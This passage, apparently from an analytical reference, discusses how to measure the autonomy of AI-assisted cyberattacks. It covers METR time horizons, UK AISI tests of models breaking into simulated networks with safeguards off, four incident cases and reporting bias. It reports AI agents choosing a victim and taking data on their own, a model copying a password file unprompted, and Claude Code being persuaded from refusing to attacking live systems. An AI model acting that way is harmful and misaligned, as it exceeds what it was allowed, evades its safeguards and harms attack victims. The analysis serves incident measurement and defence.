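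Recovery from failures is better used as supporting evidence than as a score. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, includes a benchmark of full attacks in which a model has to plan, adapt and recover from failures. The average success rate rose from 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Better recovery probably contributed, but better planning could have too, and the score doesn't separate the two. An investigator may also be unable to judge recovery, because an agent on an easy network may never fail in a way that tests it.

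### METR's time horizon

The idea of measuring an agent's work by human working time comes mainly from METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human expert time, that an agent would complete with a given probability. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the agent's success to the human time. In simplified form, the curve is:

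p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵏ)

Here p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and k sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. If h is eight hours and k is 1, the agent has an 80 percent chance on a two-hour task, so its 80 percent horizon is two hours. In this example, a headline that omits the reliability level could be off by a factor of four.

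The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an agent can work alone. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, but this speed doesn't lengthen the horizon. Running many agents in parallel doesn't lengthen it either. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up.

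This rule matters for attacks because they often involve repetitive work. For example, the ShinyHunters affiliate's 34 hours of copying login tokens would count as one hour if a skilled person could have scripted the job in an hour.

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase in a year.

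The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimates a similar horizon for cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months in November 2025 and cut that to 4.7 months by February 2026. Newer models then exceeded that trend too. The February figure assumes a limit on how much text a model may process, and AISI has since found that raising such limits changes measured capability and the apparent speed of progress. An attacker with stolen access to a model may have no reason to stay within such a limit.

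### How precise are the horizons?

The data are weakest for long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set to 228 in January, 31 of the tasks were eight hours or longer, but METR had measured human times for only five of those and estimated the rest. By May, it was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added longer tasks, many of them again with estimated human times, according to Faisal.

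Choices in the analysis matter more as models succeed at most of the available tasks. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake had cut recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent, with a smaller effect on older models. The trend in horizons is more dependable than any single value. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times contained a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people. With an error that large, a 40-hour horizon could actually be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

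Some increases in an AI system's time horizon represent more progress than others of the same proportion. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. An incident database should record the hours themselves, not just the number of doublings.

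### Why a laboratory result is not a field measurement

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that software can check. METR has found that agents do worse on messier work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data on real research tasks inside AI companies. At 80 percent reliability, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

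Part of that gap may come from Naam's conversion of other benchmark scores into METR's units. Research inside a company also depends on knowledge that METR's tasks deliberately leave out. An intruder on an unfamiliar network has little background knowledge, much like the people METR hires, so the gap could be smaller for attacks. Nobody has published a comparison that would show whether it is.

A laboratory can also hold the task constant while it changes the model. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people to one of two Claude models and gave everyone the same program to speed up. People using the newer model needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight. This is a good way to measure how much human time a better model saves, but it doesn't show whether people gave the newer model more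 freedom. They might have directed it just as closely but needed fewer corrections. Investigators can't use this method on real attacks, because attackers don't repeat the same attack with randomly chosen models.

Human working time needs another adjustment when it is used to measure incidents. METR's horizon describes a success rate, while an incident usually comes to light because an attack succeeded. Suppose a model completes a certain 40-hour stage in only 5 percent of attempts. An attacker who tries it on one target will probably fail, but one who tries it on 30 targets has a 79 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95³⁰). That success would make the longest unaided stage 40 hours, even though neither the model's ability nor the operator's involvement had changed. Reports should therefore give the number of attempts next to the longest stage.

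### The UK's network tests

AISI's tests are useful for calibration because the human role is known. Researchers choose the target and start the model, then give it no help. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt. A later version of the model completed it in six of ten attempts. The network was small and undefended, and the model started with access to it.

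AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes a harder test. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a route for the models to find. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out the conditions.

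- AISI switched off the safeguards that limit the models' help with hacking in public use.
- Automated security controls were running, but no security team was watching or responding.
- The network had no cloud systems or real users, and the models had no internet access.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they still had no login credentials.

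The three models are a good test of any proposed measure of autonomy. All of them worked without human help, so a measure of human direction should give them the same score. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical successful run was faster than GPT-6 Astra's and cost $168 instead of $429. A measure that ranked GPT-6.2 Astra as more autonomous for those reasons would be measuring speed or cost. GPT-5.6 Sol received no more help than the others, so its failures are evidence about capability.

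Investigators could also use the logs to test how well they can detect human involvement. AISI could give an analyst the network's records without the models' prompts and ask how much a person had been involved. The right answer is that people set the goal and did nothing afterwards. An analyst who found signs of regular human direction would have reason to doubt the same signs in a real case. The test would also need some runs with human help, because otherwise the analyst could score perfectly by always answering "none".

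The results also mean that, after December, a sceptic can't reasonably dismiss a report of an unaided attack on a hardened network on the grounds that no model could do it. At the 95 percent confidence level, 12 successes in 12 runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as 78 percent, which is still high. AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling" on what the models could do.

These tests don't measure real operations, though. A real attacker may have to get past safeguards, enter without a head start and avoid defenders who respond. AISI had earlier noted that its test networks had no penalty for triggering alerts, while on a real network one alert might end an attack. Above all, the tests can't show how often attackers choose to let a model work unsupervised. A criminal may approve each step of an attack that the model could have completed by itself.

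### A short record of four cases

The published facts about four of the best-known cases fill only part of a common record. Blank cells are unknown.

| | GTG-1002 | Mexican agencies | JadePuffer | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the victim | People | A person | A person | AI agents |
| Who decided to break in | People approved it | A person | | AI agents |
| Who decided to take or destroy data | People approved the final selection | | | AI agents |
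| Recorded AI activity | Thousands of requests | 5,317 commands | Over 600 pieces of attack code | About 17,600 actions |
| Human interventions | At least 4 | 1,088 prompts, plus work by hand | | None known during the attack |
| Longest unattended stretch | 1–6 hours in Anthropic's examples | | | |
| Recovery without help | Adapted to unexpected systems | | Fixed a failed login in 31 seconds | |
| Human working time of the longest unaided stage | | | | |
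| Best evidence available (rung 1–6) | 2 | 4 | 3 | 6 |

The row for human working time is empty because nobody has estimated it for any of the four. Companies have mostly published what was easiest to count, so the row for AI activity is full, but each entry uses a different unit.

The row for unattended stretches is nearly empty for a different reason. Even the Hugging Face attack, which had no known human direction, lacks a reliable figure because many of its runs ended early on 12 July and a person may have stopped them.

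*Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that the operator in the Mexican case directed every stage of the intrusion. This supports the entry on breaking in, but it doesn't fill the blank on taking data, because someone can direct a stage without making every decision in it, as when Claude copied a password file unprompted. CSIS also reports that within 40 minutes, Claude Code went from refusing reconnaissance to attacking live systems. Prompts that persuade a model to cooperate are interventions, but they contain no instructions for the attack. An investigator should count them separately, or a model that refuses more often will look less autonomous.

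### Which comparisons are possible?

The four cases can be compared in six pairs. The Hugging Face attack ranks above each of the other three because AI played at least as large a part in every known decision as it did in those cases, and AI also chose the victim.

GTG-1002 was probably more autonomous than the Mexican breach. Anthropic describes people approving a few major steps, while the Mexican operator wrote more than a thousand prompts and broke into some agencies by hand. The comparison is tentative because Anthropic counted only critical decisions and Gambit counted everything the operator typed.

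JadePuffer can't be ranked against either of them because its instructions are missing. If they contained only the victim's name and the order to start, JadePuffer would rank above both. If the operator approved each step and supplied the database password, it could rank below GTG-1002.

The only firm comparisons therefore involve the Hugging Face attack. Among the deliberate attacks, the published facts don't establish a trend.

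### Why published cases can mislead

More cases would not necessarily solve this, because companies choose which ones to publish, as Anthropic did when it picked the most notable ones for its September report. The standard for being notable also rises. In November 2025, an operation in which AI did most of the tactical work made news around the world. A year later, a company might not write up the same operation. Published cases would then become more autonomous even if attackers changed nothing.

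Better detection can also create an apparent rise, as it may have done in Anthropic's study of banned accounts. Wider use of AI can be mistaken for greater autonomy. CSIS cites a report by the security firm CrowdStrike that attacks by adversaries using AI rose 89 percent from 2024 to 2025, but most of those attacks relied on existing methods. The count would include someone who used a chatbot to polish a phishing email.

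Companies can have an interest in making an operation look more or less autonomous than it was. An AI developer may want its model to look powerful, and a security firm may want the threat to look new. A developer worried about blame has a reason to stress how much a human criminal directed its model. Companies can create any of these impressions without publishing a false statement, by choosing which real cases to describe.

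The combined effect can be large. Imagine two years with 1,000 attacks each, 100 of them highly autonomous. In the second year, companies get better at detecting autonomous attacks and lose interest in writing about the others.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Highly autonomous attacks | 100 | 100 |
| Other attacks | 900 | 900 |
| Highly autonomous attacks that companies detect | 20 | 40 |
| Other attacks that companies detect | 180 | 180 |
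| Highly autonomous attacks that companies publish | 10 | 30 |
| Other attacks that companies publish | 18 | 9 |
| Highly autonomous share of published cases | 36% | 77% |
| True share | 10% | 10% |

The published share more than doubles while the true share stays at 10 percent. A reader who counted cases instead would see highly autonomous attacks triple.

Publishing a random sample of all detected attacks would remove much of the error. The highly autonomous share of such a sample would still rise from about 10 percent in the first year to 18 percent in the second because of better detection. A company could check for this by still running its old detection method alongside the new one and separately counting the attacks the old method catches. In this example, that count would stay at 20.

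### A minimal set of fields

The fields below are this reference's own synthesis. They are meant to be few enough for a company to fill in for every case it investigates, including routine ones.

| Field | Possible entries |
|---|---|
| Choice of victim | A person named the victim; a person chose the kind of victim and AI chose the individual one; AI chose both; unknown |
| Other main decisions: breaking in, using stolen passwords, taking or destroying data, using the result | For each: a person; AI with a person's approval; AI alone; did not arise; unknown |
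| Interventions | Lowest and highest possible number, sorted into new tasks, repairs, approvals and persuasion |
| Objectives | Number the agent attempted and number it reached |
| Longest unaided stage, in human working time | Under 1 hour; 1–8 hours; 8–40 hours; over 40 hours; unknown. Also the number of attempts |
| Coverage | Which stages, models and records the reporter could not see |
| Selection | Every case; a random sample; or chosen as notable. Also the number of cases detected in the same period |
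| Evidence grade | 1 to 6 on the ladder of evidence, given separately for each field above |

The count should start at the first action against a target, with any work on the scaffold described separately.

A database must record "unknown" separately from "none". The number of interventions in JadePuffer is unknown, and storing it as zero would treat missing evidence as evidence of autonomy. A partly known number can be recorded as a range. GTG-1002 had at least four interventions, but the maximum is unknown because Anthropic listed only the critical ones. Two cases clearly differ in the number of interventions only if their ranges don't overlap after allowing for the number of objectives.

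Broad bands are enough for estimating human working time. Experts may disagree over whether a stage would have taken a person ten hours or 25, but both estimates fall in the same band. Disagreement matters more near the boundary between two bands, so the form should let experts select both.

The list excludes action share and fan-out because they are too easy to inflate. It also excludes recovery, which is more useful for explaining who made a decision.

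### Should there be one headline number?

Journalists and legislators will quote a single number even if investigators don't recommend one. The figure of 80 to 90 percent spread widely although nobody knew how Anthropic had calculated it. If several companies defined the number together in advance, it would at least mean the same thing each time, and no company could choose the calculation that made its case look most dramatic.

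The best measure is probably the share of incidents, in a random sample, in which AI made every main decision after someone had chosen the victim. Suppose a sample of 50 contains four such incidents, 36 in which a person made or approved at least one of the decisions, and ten with too little evidence to tell. The share would be between 8 and 28 percent, depending on how many of the ten qualify. If the next year's range were 14 to 30 percent, the two ranges would overlap, and nobody could conclude from them that autonomy had risen. Chance differences between samples would add to the uncertainty.

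The main objection is that such a number would miss a lot of change. An operation with one human approval and one with a thousand prompts would both count as "no", so attackers could cut their involvement by 99 percent without changing the number. The number also leaves out who chose the victim, which most clearly separates the Hugging Face attack from the others. Adding that decision would make the definition stricter, but then almost every attack would fail it and the number would stay near zero for years.

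A weighted score could reflect smaller changes, but someone would have to decide how many approvals should count as much as one choice of victim, and there is no good basis for deciding that. The simple share is therefore preferable, as long as companies publish the underlying fields with it and nobody applies it to a single incident, where it can only be 0 or 100 percent.
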